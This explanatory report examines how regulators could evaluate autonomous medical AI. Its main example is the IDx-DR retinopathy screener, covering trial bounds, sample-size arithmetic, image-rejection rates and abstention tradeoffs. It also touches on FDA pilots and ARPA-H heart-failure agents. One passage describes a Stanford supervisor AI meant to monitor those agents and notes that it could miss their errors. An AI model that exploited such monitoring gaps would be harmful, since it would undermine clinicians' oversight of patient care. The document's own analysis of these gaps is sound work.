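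The agent would support people with heart failure between visits and call on the clinical team when needed. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) lists tasks that a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as judging whether a patient is in heart failure or increasing a medication. Haider Warraich, the program's manager, said one condition was chosen partly because the FDA needs an intended use.

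Heart failure is still a much broader subject than one threshold of retinopathy. ARPA-H told applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the agent would also have to manage a patient's high blood pressure, as part of full chronic care. It also said it preferred more automation, and it left applicants to propose how they would prove safety.

Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each building an agent. Atman is putting a spoken interface on a decision engine based on clinical evidence. Tempus is adding continuous monitoring to an existing patient app. UpDoc's insulin software separates conversation from dosing, and the company plans a similar division for its agent, with rules written by clinicians checking every proposed action before the agent carries it out. So at least one team is leaving the final decision to fixed rules, even though the program favors more automation.

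Stanford University is building a second AI system to supervise the agents after deployment. It would filter out unusual outputs, screen the rest with rules, and send difficult cases to an auditing agent that explains its reasoning. The supervisor could review far more conversations than clinicians can. But it may miss the agents' errors if it relies on the same patient records or a similar language model.

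Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in their health systems, and Kaiser plans shadow deployments and randomized trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the program independently. The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, so the agency may have to decide on an autonomous heart failure agent around the end of 2028 or early 2029.

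### TEMPO: collecting evidence during use

The FDA is already trying a limited version of the trade, accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. Its *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) announced a program in which selected companies may offer devices for certain chronic conditions before the FDA has authorized them for that use. The agency agrees not to enforce some requirements, and in return the companies collect patient data, share it with the agency and later apply for authorization.

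The pilot is linked to a Medicare payment model called ACCESS, which is unrelated to the eye-screening trial of the same name. Medicare ties these payments to measurable improvements in patients' health. That gives companies a reason to measure outcomes, which few makers of AI devices have done. However, in its notice the FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but not a comparison group. If patients join when their blood pressure is unusually high, many will improve whatever the software does.

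The FDA selected its first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, in July 2026. The agency cautions in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for these uses. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Two of the four devices use generative AI: Cadence Solutions' software, which helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs, and Limbic's voice agent, which delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone.

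TEMPO cannot show whether the trade would be safe for autonomous systems, because the FDA limits the pilot to devices used alongside clinician-supervised care and screens out those with a potential for serious risk. MedTech Dive reports, for example, that a clinician oversees Limbic's therapy. The pilot may still show whether companies can collect useful data and whether the FDA acts on it.

### Legal authority

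The FDA says its discussion paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to adopt these ideas. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new authority.

FDA authorization would not by itself give software the legal standing of a doctor, because states decide who may practice medicine. Bergman and coauthors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. A narrower bill in Congress would let AI prescribe drugs with state approval, but Penn LDI notes that it has not left committee.

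Bergman would also give the institution that deploys a system real responsibility for it, including the duty to test it on its own patients. Provider groups and Abràmoff would instead put responsibility on the developer. A doctor's license names one person who can lose it, and the licensing proposals need an equally clear rule about who is responsible for software that several companies built and a clinic chose to use.

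Formal policy may take a long time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came only years later. In the meantime, individual decisions set policy. An ADVOCATE agent could therefore set a precedent before any guidance exists, as IDx-DR did.

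Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the public comments came from patients, providers and device companies. RAPS describes their advice as competing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and developers of the underlying models, supports the two-axis grid but wants the FDA to refine it (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

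### What counts as passing

The FDA has not said what score would be good enough. Covington's lawyers note that the agency does not specify the level of evidence for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to its three device classes. Lenz sees a more basic omission in the discussion paper. Companies normally derive their passing criteria from a specification of what the device should do, and the paper does not explain how to write one for software whose answers vary.

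For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice." The choice could determine whether the device passes. Suppose that, by the panel's standard, a device gives acceptable advice in 85 of 100 cases and a typical clinician does so in 80. The device does better than the typical clinician but falls short of the panel's standard in 15 cases, some of which may be dangerous.

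Sample size is also unsettled, and the FDA asks for advice on it. The IDx-DR trial's sensitivity estimate had a wide margin of error for a single disease, and a broad system would need evidence for many diseases and groups of patients. If an emergency occurs in one of every 500 visits, 1,000 supervised visits would include only about two. Even if clinicians found no serious errors in those 1,000 visits, the true rate could be about 3 per 1,000. One doctor with that error rate would harm a limited number of patients, but a system that handled a million visits a year could make 3,000 serious errors.

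Benchmarks can supply thousands of simulated emergencies, but their value depends on whether success in simulation predicts success with patients. Doctors' exam results are supplemented by years of observed practice and long experience of which human skills tend to go together. A language model may answer a difficult question and then fail an easy one, so a good average score could hide dangerous gaps. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on psychometrics for medical AI, proposes measuring the underlying abilities that a task requires and using them to predict where a system will fail. A clinic could then accept outputs very likely to be right, reject those likely to be wrong, and send borderline cases to a human. This would give a broad system something like IDx-DR's built-in abstention, provided the predictions were accurate for the patients hardest to diagnose.

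## What a bounded question makes provable and what it leaves unseen

The FDA has not settled how many cases a broad system must pass, but for IDx-DR the number was fairly easy to work out. The device answers one question about one kind of patient, so researchers could recruit several hundred such patients, compare the software's results with expert grades, and calculate an error rate with a known margin. Because the device is so narrow, a patient can leave with a correct negative result and an eye disease that the software is not designed to detect.

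### Five bounds and a trial to match

The authorization restricts IDx-DR in five main ways, and Abràmoff and colleagues built the same restrictions into their trial.

| Bound | In the authorization | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no diagnosis of retinopathy | People aged 22 or older who fit that description and had no visual symptoms |
| Camera | The Topcon NW400 | The same model |
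| Photographs | Two of each eye, centered on the optic disc and the fovea | The same set, taken by newly trained office staff |
| Disease | One threshold, more than mild retinopathy | Expert grades for the same threshold |
| Software | The version the FDA reviewed | One version, which the company could not change during the trial |

An error rate from a trial applies to later patients only if they resemble the trial's participants. With these bounds they largely should, because an office that follows the label will photograph the same kind of patient, with the same camera, for the same purpose. If the FDA had authorized the software for any camera and any eye disease, no group of 900 people could have represented all the cases in which it would be used.

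Using a single camera model also made it easy to check whether results depended on the operator. In a side study described in the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 24 people each had the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two NW400 cameras. The software rejected five of the 240 sets of photographs. All but one of the remaining 235 results agreed with the same person's other results.

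Bounding the question does not guarantee that a trial represents every kind of eligible patient well. Only 12 of the 819 people in the main accuracy analysis were Asian, and about 7% of participants had type 1 diabetes. The trial could establish a sensitivity for the whole group, but it had too few people in either subgroup to establish a precise one for them.

### The arithmetic of sample size

Suppose researchers expect a sensitivity of about 87%, as in the trial, and want a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points either way. The usual approximation for the number of diseased patients they need is

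*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin. With *p* = 0.87 and *d* = 0.05, *n* is about 174.

Only participants with the disease count toward the 174 needed. If 24% of participants have it, as in the trial, researchers need about 725 participants (174 ÷ 0.24). If 1% have it, they need 17,400.

Abràmoff and colleagues planned for 149 participants with the disease and 682 without it. They needed fewer diseased participants than in this example because they only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, not estimate it to within 5 points. The main analysis included 500 people recruited without regard to blood sugar, of whom 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, they would have needed about 900 people to find 174 cases.

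The same participants can help to test for several diseases, so the trial need not grow in proportion to the number of diseases. If software looked for ten diseases that each affected 1% of patients, 17,400 participants would provide about 174 cases of each. But with ten independent estimates, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be off by more than 5 percentage points. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, a simple correction raises the requirement to about 357 cases per disease, or 35,700 participants. The trial must also be large enough to include enough cases of the rarest disease. If that disease affects one person in 10,000, even the original 174 cases would require 1.74 million participants. Every participant would also need a reliable diagnosis for every disease, which may require more than photographs.

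*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* warns against recruiting known patients from eye clinics to avoid these numbers. Clinicians have already recognized the disease in these patients, so a sample of them contains too many easy cases.

A larger trial cannot solve the problem of measuring sensitivity when the question is open-ended. Researchers need a list of diseases and a population in which each one occurs at some rate, but neither stays fixed if software answers whatever patients ask. The mix of cases depends on who uses the software and what they choose to mention, and it changes as people find new uses for it.

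A regulator could still define a population, such as every adult who visits certain clinics in a given month, and estimate how often the software's advice is acceptable. But that rate could be high even if the software missed most cases of a rare disease, since few visits would involve that disease.

### What it took to change one bound

A narrow scope lets a company change one part of a device and test only that part. According to the record at Innolitics, the FDA cleared an update to IDx-DR in 2021 without new clinical data. The update included changes to the on-screen instructions for taking the photographs, and the company's submission said the changes did not affect clinical performance.

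A year later Digital Diagnostics replaced the algorithm that judges image quality, and this time it submitted accuracy data. It did not have to recruit anyone because it ran the new software on stored photographs from the original trial, according to the clearance record for version 2.3 (K213037, also reproduced by Innolitics). Images and usable expert grades were available for 850 participants. Accuracy hardly changed, though the new version gave no disease result for 41 people, compared with 31 for the original.

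The company could reuse the photographs because the patients, camera and disease threshold had not changed. But old photographs cannot fully test a new quality check. Operators in the trial stopped taking photographs once the original algorithm accepted them, so if the new one would have rejected those images, nobody can know whether another attempt would have succeeded. A company that tests every update on the same 850 people may also gradually tune its software to them.

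Changing the camera required a new trial, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias*. In 2023 the company tested a version called LumineticsGo with the RetinaVue 700, a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye instead of two. The photographs cover less of the retina and have lower contrast, so the company had adapted the algorithm. After two hours of training, staff at eight primary care offices photographed adults with diabetes and no known retinal disease. The researchers could fully analyze the results of 567 of the 626 people who enrolled. As before, the Wisconsin reading center graded wider stereo photographs and OCT scans for comparison.

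| | Original trial | Version 2.3 on stored photographs | Handheld camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 819 | 809 | 567 |
| Participants with the disease | 198 | 195 | 221 |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 90.1% | 82.2% |

The drop in sensitivity is slightly smaller than it looks, because the handheld study counted swelling that only the OCT scans revealed. When Abràmoff and colleagues also counted such swelling in the original trial, sensitivity was 85.9%. The handheld results ruled out the same minimum values as in the original trial, but the researchers give the FDA's sensitivity threshold as 80%, compared with 85% in the original trial.

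The handheld system missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, mainly because the damage lay outside the photographed area. The Wisconsin readers graded the same photographs and missed those 14 plus nine more. The researchers concluded that none of the 14 eyes needed immediate treatment. In the original trial, which counted people rather than eyes, the software missed four of 51 participants with vision-threatening disease.

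The researchers argue that a cheaper camera could still find more disease overall. They multiply sensitivity by the share of patients who get a result and the share of the population that the device reaches. Before accounting for reach, the tabletop system scores 0.872 × 0.961 = 0.838 and the handheld one 0.815 × 0.958 = 0.781. The handheld system would therefore find more cases if it reached more than about 7% more people. The calculation does not include false alarms, which the handheld system gave to about 18% of people without the disease, compared with about 10% in the original trial.

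The change was also slow. When Digital Diagnostics announced its partnership with the camera's maker, Baxter, it expected FDA clearance by early 2023. The trial didn't begin until March of that year, and the paper on it, published in December 2024, still describes authorization as a future step. A competitor, AEYE Health, obtained clearance for a handheld camera based on two prospective studies, with sensitivity of 92% to 93%, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. That figure may not be comparable, because the choice of reference standard can change the result so much.

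Regulators also differ on how narrowly to restrict the cameras a device can use. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reported that EyeArt's US clearance covered two Canon models. But the European version of Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* allows IDx-DR to analyze color images from digital retinal cameras in general. The broader wording makes the device easier to adopt, but a clinic with an unusual camera has less reason to assume that the trial's error rate applies.

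### What a negative result leaves out

IDx-DR has no output for glaucoma, macular degeneration or tumors. Among the 819 participants in the original trial, the reading center noted 11 with an enlarged optic cup (the hollow in the head of the optic nerve), which can be a sign of glaucoma. It noted 26 with either deposits called drusen or wasting of the pigmented layer beneath the retina, both possible signs of age-related macular degeneration.

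The software reported retinopathy in five of the 11 and 13 of the 26, so those people were due a referral anyway. The others, up to 19 people, received a negative result. That is nearly as many as the 25 whose retinopathy the software missed, but many of the 19 probably had nothing that needed treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had some form of glaucoma, but caution that they did not design the trial to measure this.

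Human graders in diabetic screening programs report other eye disease far more often than the trial did. *Ocular biomarkers*, a paper on incidental findings in retinal photographs, cites programs in which the rate of other eye disease that warranted referral ranged from 24% to 45%. The trial excluded people with visual symptoms, and its reading center's job was to grade retinopathy, which may explain much of the difference. In ordinary use, the share of patients who leave with an unmentioned eye disease could be well above the trial's 2%.

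How much this matters depends on whether finding the disease early would help. Abràmoff and colleagues defend the narrow question partly by arguing that good evidence supports screening for diabetic retinopathy but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy*, a study of software in New Zealand, cites an analysis of Auckland's screening program that reached a similar view on glaucoma. That analysis found only three other conditions important enough to look for systematically: severe hypertensive retinopathy, blocked retinal veins and macular degeneration.

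Some other eye conditions cause bleeding that retinopathy software can detect. THEIA flagged three patients with a blocked vein as having significant retinopathy, so the diagnosis was wrong but the referral was useful. Patients with glaucoma, eye tumors or detached retinas cannot rely on being referred this way. Keane and Topol warned that the device would inevitably encounter such tumors and detachments.

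A patient may also take "negative" to mean that their eyes are healthy, although the result includes nothing about other diseases. The original trial could not measure this false reassurance, because the clinics' staff never learned the disease results. Savoy warned that people might put off a full eye exam, but gave no measured rate.

Even for retinopathy, a negative result can include mild disease, because the system tests only for "more than mild." In the handheld study, 137 of 1,073 eyes were at level 20 on the ETDRS scale, the highest level below the threshold. Patients with mild disease should not wait two years for their next exam, as some people with clear exams can, so they need to follow the advice to rescreen in 12 months.

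### Software that looks for more than one disease

Software that looks for several diseases could narrow this gap, but it may be much better at finding some than others. *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* tested a group of algorithms on 5,918 photographs from occupational health checkups. The combined system's sensitivity for any abnormality was 92.9%, while sensitivity for individual diseases was 93.8% for macular degeneration, 81.1% for diabetic retinopathy and only 53.6% for glaucoma. Readers could not tell from the combined figure how often the glaucoma algorithm missed the disease, which is a good reason for the FDA to require accuracy data on each endpoint that retinal software reports.

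Using a system on a broader group of patients can also cause misdiagnoses. In *AI in the Shadows*, doctors used another retinal system, Medios AI, on 98 people with cancer. It flagged ten of them for diabetic retinopathy, but only two had it. The other eight had similar retinal damage caused by leukemia. Restricting a retinopathy test to people with diabetes makes this mistake less likely, because diabetes is then a much more probable cause of retinal bleeding.

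Companies can also add diseases through separate products. *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA cleared Dr Noon CVD, which uses retinal photographs to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A clinic might eventually run several such programs on one set of photographs, each with its own tested error rate. But false alarms would accumulate. If ten independent programs each cleared 95% of healthy patients, only about 60% of them would pass all ten.

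### Who keeps the device within its bounds

The disease threshold is IDx-DR's firmest bound, because the software can give only the results the company built into it. A clinic also cannot change the software version, because the analysis runs on the company's server. Since the 2021 update, the software has also checked whether the clinic submitted the required number of photographs of each eye.

The clinic must enforce the limits on which patients can be tested. According to the FDA records for both updates, the analysis requires no information except the photographs, so the software cannot confirm that a patient has diabetes, is old enough or is not pregnant. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports on ACCESS, a registered trial that openly tested people as young as 8, but a busy clinic could test someone below the label's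 minimum age of 22 by mistake.

Staff can ask about a patient's history, but the patient may not know it. Keane and Topol point out that people with retinopathy often miss eye appointments and may be unaware of treatment they have had. A patient like this could take the test even though the label excludes them.

The limit on cameras also relies on a warning. In the US version of its *Indications for Use*, Digital Diagnostics tells users not to submit photographs from any camera except the NW400, which suggests that the software does not reliably reject them. A technical lock looks feasible because the system now accepts DICOM files, a standard medical image format that can record which camera took the picture. Software could similarly check a patient's age and diagnoses in the medical record and block use outside the label. But it would not exclude a patient whose past laser treatment was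 missing from the record.

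## Whether refusing to read poor images is enough

IDx-DR withholds a diagnosis when it detects that a photograph is too poor to read, and the clinic must then retest or refer the patient. It cannot detect whether a patient fits its label. Withholding a diagnosis protects patients only to the extent that poor photographs cause the software's mistakes, and only if those who get no diagnosis are then examined.

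### Three reasons to withhold an answer

A diagnostic system may need to abstain because the input is poor, the case is outside the intended use, or the system has low confidence in its answer. These problems can occur separately. An eligible patient's photograph may be blurred, while a sharp photograph may come from someone without diabetes, who is ineligible. Even when the patient is eligible and the photograph is excellent, the answer may be doubtful because a few faint lesions put the patient near the threshold for "more than mild" disease.

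IDx-DR withholds a result only when the images are poor. It cannot check whether a patient is eligible, and it has no output for uncertain cases. Abràmoff and colleagues describe a preset threshold and two possible disease results, so a patient just above the threshold gets the same result as one far above it.

In the trial's main analysis, all 90 wrong results came from photographs that had passed the quality check. Some of the false alarms may have been caused by reflections from the inner surface of the retina, which is often highly reflective in younger people. Software can mistake these reflections for exudates, and Abràmoff and colleagues think this is why specificity was higher in people over 65. A quality check would not catch this problem, because a photograph with these reflections can be sharp and well lit.

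Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, argue that screening software should report how certain its diagnosis is as well as how good the image is. They write that image quality currently determines only whether the software gives a diagnosis, and that users learn nothing about how reliable that diagnosis is.

### The trade between answers and errors

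A system that abstains when it is unsure makes fewer mistakes but also answers fewer patients. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best place to stop answering. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs *d*. If the most likely answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The system should therefore answer only when

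*p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

If a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer when it is at least 80% sure, and that threshold rises to 90% if a refusal is only a tenth as bad.

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Probability that the answer is right | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 98% | 14 |
| Less clear | 200 | 85% | 30 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 60% | 40 |

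A system that answers all 1,000 patients makes 84 errors, a rate of 8.4%. If it refuses the doubtful cases, the error rate among the 900 patients it answers falls to 4.9%. If it also refuses the less clear cases, the rate falls to 2%, but this withholds 170 right answers to prevent 30 wrong ones. An error rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of patients got an answer.

After Digital Diagnostics replaced IDx-DR's image-quality algorithm, the software gave results for ten fewer of the trial's participants. The number of wrong results fell from 90 to 85, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), a copy of the FDA record for the update. On balance, half of the ten withheld results would have been wrong, compared with 11% of all the original results. Poor image quality therefore seems to predict error, although ten patients are too few to say how strongly. Most of the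 software's errors still remained after the update.

An AI that declined to decide doubtful cases might miss less disease. But in eye screening, a refusal usually leads to a referral, as a positive result does, so refusing cases just below the threshold has almost the same effect as lowering it. Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the threshold for RetCAD, a system that scores retinopathy from 0 to 5. At the manufacturer's setting, its sensitivity for more than mild disease was 70.4% and its specificity was 93.9%. Counting every score above 0.1 as a referral raised sensitivity to 93.6% and lowered specificity to about 69%. The researchers chose the new threshold using the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere. A separate "unsure" result would improve on a lower threshold only if a step short of referral, such as a second photograph or a remote human reader, could settle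 the doubt.

Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities. Among answers that a system rates as 90% certain, about nine in ten should be right. A developer can check this in patients like those in a trial, but the probabilities may be wrong for patients who differ from them. For example, Medios AI mistook leukemia damage for diabetic retinopathy, and a confidence score might have been high because the two look similar. A confidence check therefore can't replace an eligibility check.

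### Rejected photographs in the trial

The trial obtained a result for about 96% of participants, but this depended on retaking photographs and using eyedrops. According to the 2022 record, the original software could read only 62.7% of participants' first sets of photographs.

The FDA's 2018 summary, reproduced by Innolitics, shows how the other participants got their results. Of these, 64.7% got one on the first attempt and 11.7% after one or two retakes. The remaining 23.6% needed drops to dilate their pupils, and most of them then got a result on the first attempt. Without the drops, about 27% of all participants would have had no result.

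Retakes cannot help everyone, because some eyes are hard to photograph. In the trial's side study of repeated tests, all five rejected sets of photographs came from the same person. In the main trial, people with cataracts needed more attempts and were more likely to need eye drops.

The records disagree about how many of the rejected participants had more than mild retinopathy. The FDA's summary reports ten of 38 (26%), though it also gives 33 as the number of rejections. The trial paper reports ten of 33 (30%), and the accuracy figures in the 2022 record imply five of 31 (16%). With so few people, none of these shares is clearly different from the 24% among participants who got a result, and none suggests that rejected patients are safe to ignore.

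The published sensitivity of 87.4% leaves out the people whose images the program rejected, counted here as 38. If the clinic refers all 38 and an eye specialist examines them, the program finds 183 of the 208 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 88.0%. However, 28 of the 38 do not have the disease, so referring them lowers specificity to 85.7% (556 of 649). If nobody follows up the 38, the program finds only 173 of the 208, and sensitivity is 83.2%.

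### Rejection rates in clinics

Conditions in a clinic can lead software to reject many images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes nurses' early use of Google's software in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small. A rejected image meant a referral to a specialist, and some patients would have had to travel far to see one.

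Later work in Thailand went better. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that a prospective national program used Google's type of real-time screening on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, with a sensitivity of 91.4% for vision-threatening disease. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, says that giving the operator immediate feedback reduced the share of unreadable images there. Some of those patients also had their pupils dilated.

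IDx-DR has had high rejection rates where clinics did not use dilating drops. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* lists Stanford's screening program as using the software without dilation. In the program's first year, the software could grade 62.3% of cases. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* that this rose to 71.2% after the program introduced more training and reports on how each clinic used its camera.

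Poschkamp and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a specialized diabetes center in Karlsburg, Germany, again without drops. The software rejected the photographs of 25.5% of them. Another 7.8% had no photographs or an incomplete set, a group that can include people with only one eye, since IDx-DR requires two images of each eye. Many of these patients were outside the US label, and some were children.

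In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) used Medios AI with a smartphone-based camera at a general outpatient department in Liberia. They report that 11.7% of participants had no gradable eye, but this excludes 232 people whose eye conditions, mostly dense cataracts, prevented adequate photographs. Including them raises the figure to 24.6%. Among the participants with known diabetes who remained in the study, 35% had no gradable eye.

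| Setting | Software | Eyedrops | People without a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial, first attempt | IDx-DR | No | 37.3% |
| US trial, all attempts | IDx-DR | If needed | About 4% |
| Stanford, first year | IDx-DR | No | 37.7% |
| Stanford, second year | IDx-DR | No | 28.8% |
| Karlsburg | IDx-DR | No | 33.3% |
| Liberia, including the 232 | Medios AI | No | 24.6% |

The rates at Stanford and Karlsburg are close to what we would expect from the trial if no drops were used, and they do not show that the software is unusually strict about image quality. An ophthalmologist who reviewed the Karlsburg photographs judged the images readable for only 70.9% of patients, compared with 66.7% for IDx-DR.

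Other programs have rejected far fewer images. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that only four of 1,996 images were ungradable when a program used EyeArt with the same camera model and no drops. In a Chinese study, *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, 5.4% of patients did not complete the imaging, and the researchers excluded 3.0% of the remaining eyes for poor image quality. A low rejection rate may reflect skilled photographers or patients with clearer eyes, but it may also come from a more lenient quality check. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to run several systems on the same photographs and compare their errors.

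Good photographs are hard to get in primary care. In a study at Temple University, images from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two ophthalmology clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*.

### Choosing whom to dilate

Dilating drops solve much of the problem, but they take time. In the IDx-DR trial, staff waited until the pupils were wide enough or 30 minutes had passed. AEYE Health, which sells a competing system, argues in Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues' *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) that only eye care providers can dilate pupils, which would defeat the purpose of screening in primary care. The IDx-DR trial's primary care sites did use drops, which contradicts the claim that only eye care providers can, but a busy office may still not want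 to use them.

AEYE's system needs one photograph of each eye instead of two. It gave a result for more than 99% of participants in the company's trials, and 88% of those in the first trial did not need drops. Part of the advantage is that fewer photographs have to be good enough. If each photograph independently has a 95% chance of passing, all four will pass in 81% of patients, while two will pass in 90%. However, one photograph per eye captures less of the retina than two.

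Johns Hopkins Medicine looked for a way to use dilating drops only where they would help. *Risk factors for nondiagnostic imaging in a real world deployment* (2024) examined patients tested at its clinics between August 2020 and May 2021, before the clinics began dilating patients after failed imaging attempts. Each additional ten years of age roughly doubled the odds of getting no result. Smoking nearly tripled the odds, and type 1 diabetes multiplied them by almost six, though the diabetes estimate is very imprecise.

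The researchers then built a model to predict who would need drops, so that staff could dilate those patients before the first photograph. Given one patient who would get a result and one who would not, the model would rank them correctly about 76% of the time. It would prevent some failed attempts, but some patients would get drops they did not need and others would still have to wait.

### Whether rejected patients get an exam

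When the device cannot read an image, withholding a result is the least harmful outcome only if someone examines the patient afterward. Published figures seldom separate patients with no result from those with a positive one. Johns Hopkins referred both groups. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) found that the screening program was associated with more eye care visits by at-risk patients, but this does not show how many patients with rejected images went.

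In the Liberian study, Sam and colleagues referred 739 people to an eye clinic because their images were inadequate or because they had other eye findings, and 218 of them (29.5%) attended and had a dilated exam. The clinic diagnosed ten people with retinopathy that needed referral. Graders had already found nine of them from the photographs, but the tenth had ungradable images, so the disease would have gone undetected without the visit. The other 521 people did not complete an exam, and nobody knows how many of them had retinopathy.

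Attendance matters much more when a program rejects many patients. If *r* is the share of diseased patients who get no result, *s* is the software's sensitivity among the rest, and *f* is the share of rejected diseased patients who have an exam, the program's overall sensitivity is

(1 − *r*)*s* + *rf*,

assuming that the exam finds the disease. In the US trial, *r* was about 5%. At Karlsburg it was 42%, because 130 of the 313 patients with more than mild disease had no result from IDx-DR.

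| Rejected patients who have an exam | Overall sensitivity, US trial | Overall sensitivity, Karlsburg |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.0% | 94.2% |
| Half | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| 29.5%, as in Liberia | 84.6% | 65.0% |
| None | 83.2% | 52.7% |

The Liberian figure is only an illustration, since that clinic referred people for several reasons. Still, IDx-DR's sensitivity on readable images at Karlsburg was 90.2%, slightly higher than in the US trial. A clinic that looked only at this figure would not notice that the program might be missing a third or more of the disease.

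Staff could not photograph 98 patients at all, and the Karlsburg results imply that 46 of them, nearly half, had more than mild retinopathy. The share was about 18% among patients whose photographs were incomplete or rejected by IDx-DR, close to the 16% among those who received a result. A screening program that records only the software's rejections could therefore overlook the people who most need an exam.

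Referring everyone without a result is safer, but at Karlsburg it would have sent 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, 571 of them only because IDx-DR had given no result. Passing the rejected photographs to a human reader would probably have settled few of these cases, because the ophthalmologist found nearly as many images unreadable as IDx-DR did. Using drops to dilate patients' pupils at the first visit would have been more useful.

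A clinic can also check whether patients follow its referrals. In the northern Indian pilot described in *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, staff told patients with ungradable images to visit the district hospital, then telephoned a month later to ask whether they had gone. Even patients who know the test found something often miss their appointments, and those told only that their photographs were unclear may see less reason to go.

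### What could replace an image check for free text

Software can judge the focus and exposure of a photograph before checking it for disease, but free text has no equally simple measure of quality. Suppose a woman writes that she has had a headache for two days and asks which painkiller to take. Her message is clear, but she does not mention that she takes a blood thinner, which makes some painkillers dangerous.

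For a narrow task, a developer could replace the image check with a list of required facts. The software would not recommend a painkiller until it knew the patient's age, other medicines, allergies and warning symptoms. If she could not supply them, it would send her to a clinician. Fixed rules could enforce the list without a language model's judgment. The list works less well as the range of questions grows, because the facts that matter depend on what is wrong with the patient, which the system does not yet know.

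Conversational software can ask patients about eligibility, which gives it one advantage over software that only reads photographs. A text-based version of IDx-DR's label check could ask whether a patient is pregnant or has had laser treatment. The answers would sometimes be wrong, but IDx-DR does not collect this information.

Low confidence is the hardest of the three problems to detect. A developer could ask a model for the probability that its answer is right and compare those probabilities with the outcomes in a large set of cases. Another method is to run the model on the same case several times and have it abstain if its answers differ. Neither method is reliable when the model confidently makes the same mistake every time.

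In experiments, older language models often answered when they should not have. Griot and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested 12 models, including a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They added "none of the above" and "I don't know" to multiple-choice medical questions and asked about an organ that does not exist. The models did well on ordinary questions but often failed to identify questions they could not answer, and they gave confident answers even when no correct option was available.

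Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "none of the other answers." The accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 that reasons at length before answering, had the smallest drop.

These results do not establish how often the models on sale in late 2026 would defer. Multiple-choice questions also test only part of the skill, because a model in a conversation must detect a missing fact without being offered an "I don't know" option. A realistic test would remove important facts from some patients' histories and leave others complete, then count the unsafe answers and the unnecessary refusals, as the FDA proposes to do for generative devices.

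Even a justified refusal can affect the judgment of the person who receives it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* also tested what happened when the software hid its unreliable predictions and told clinicians that it was abstaining. This restored most of the accuracy they had lost by seeing wrong predictions. But they missed more diagnoses than when they worked without AI, perhaps because some took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

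## Whether referral and repeat screening protect patients

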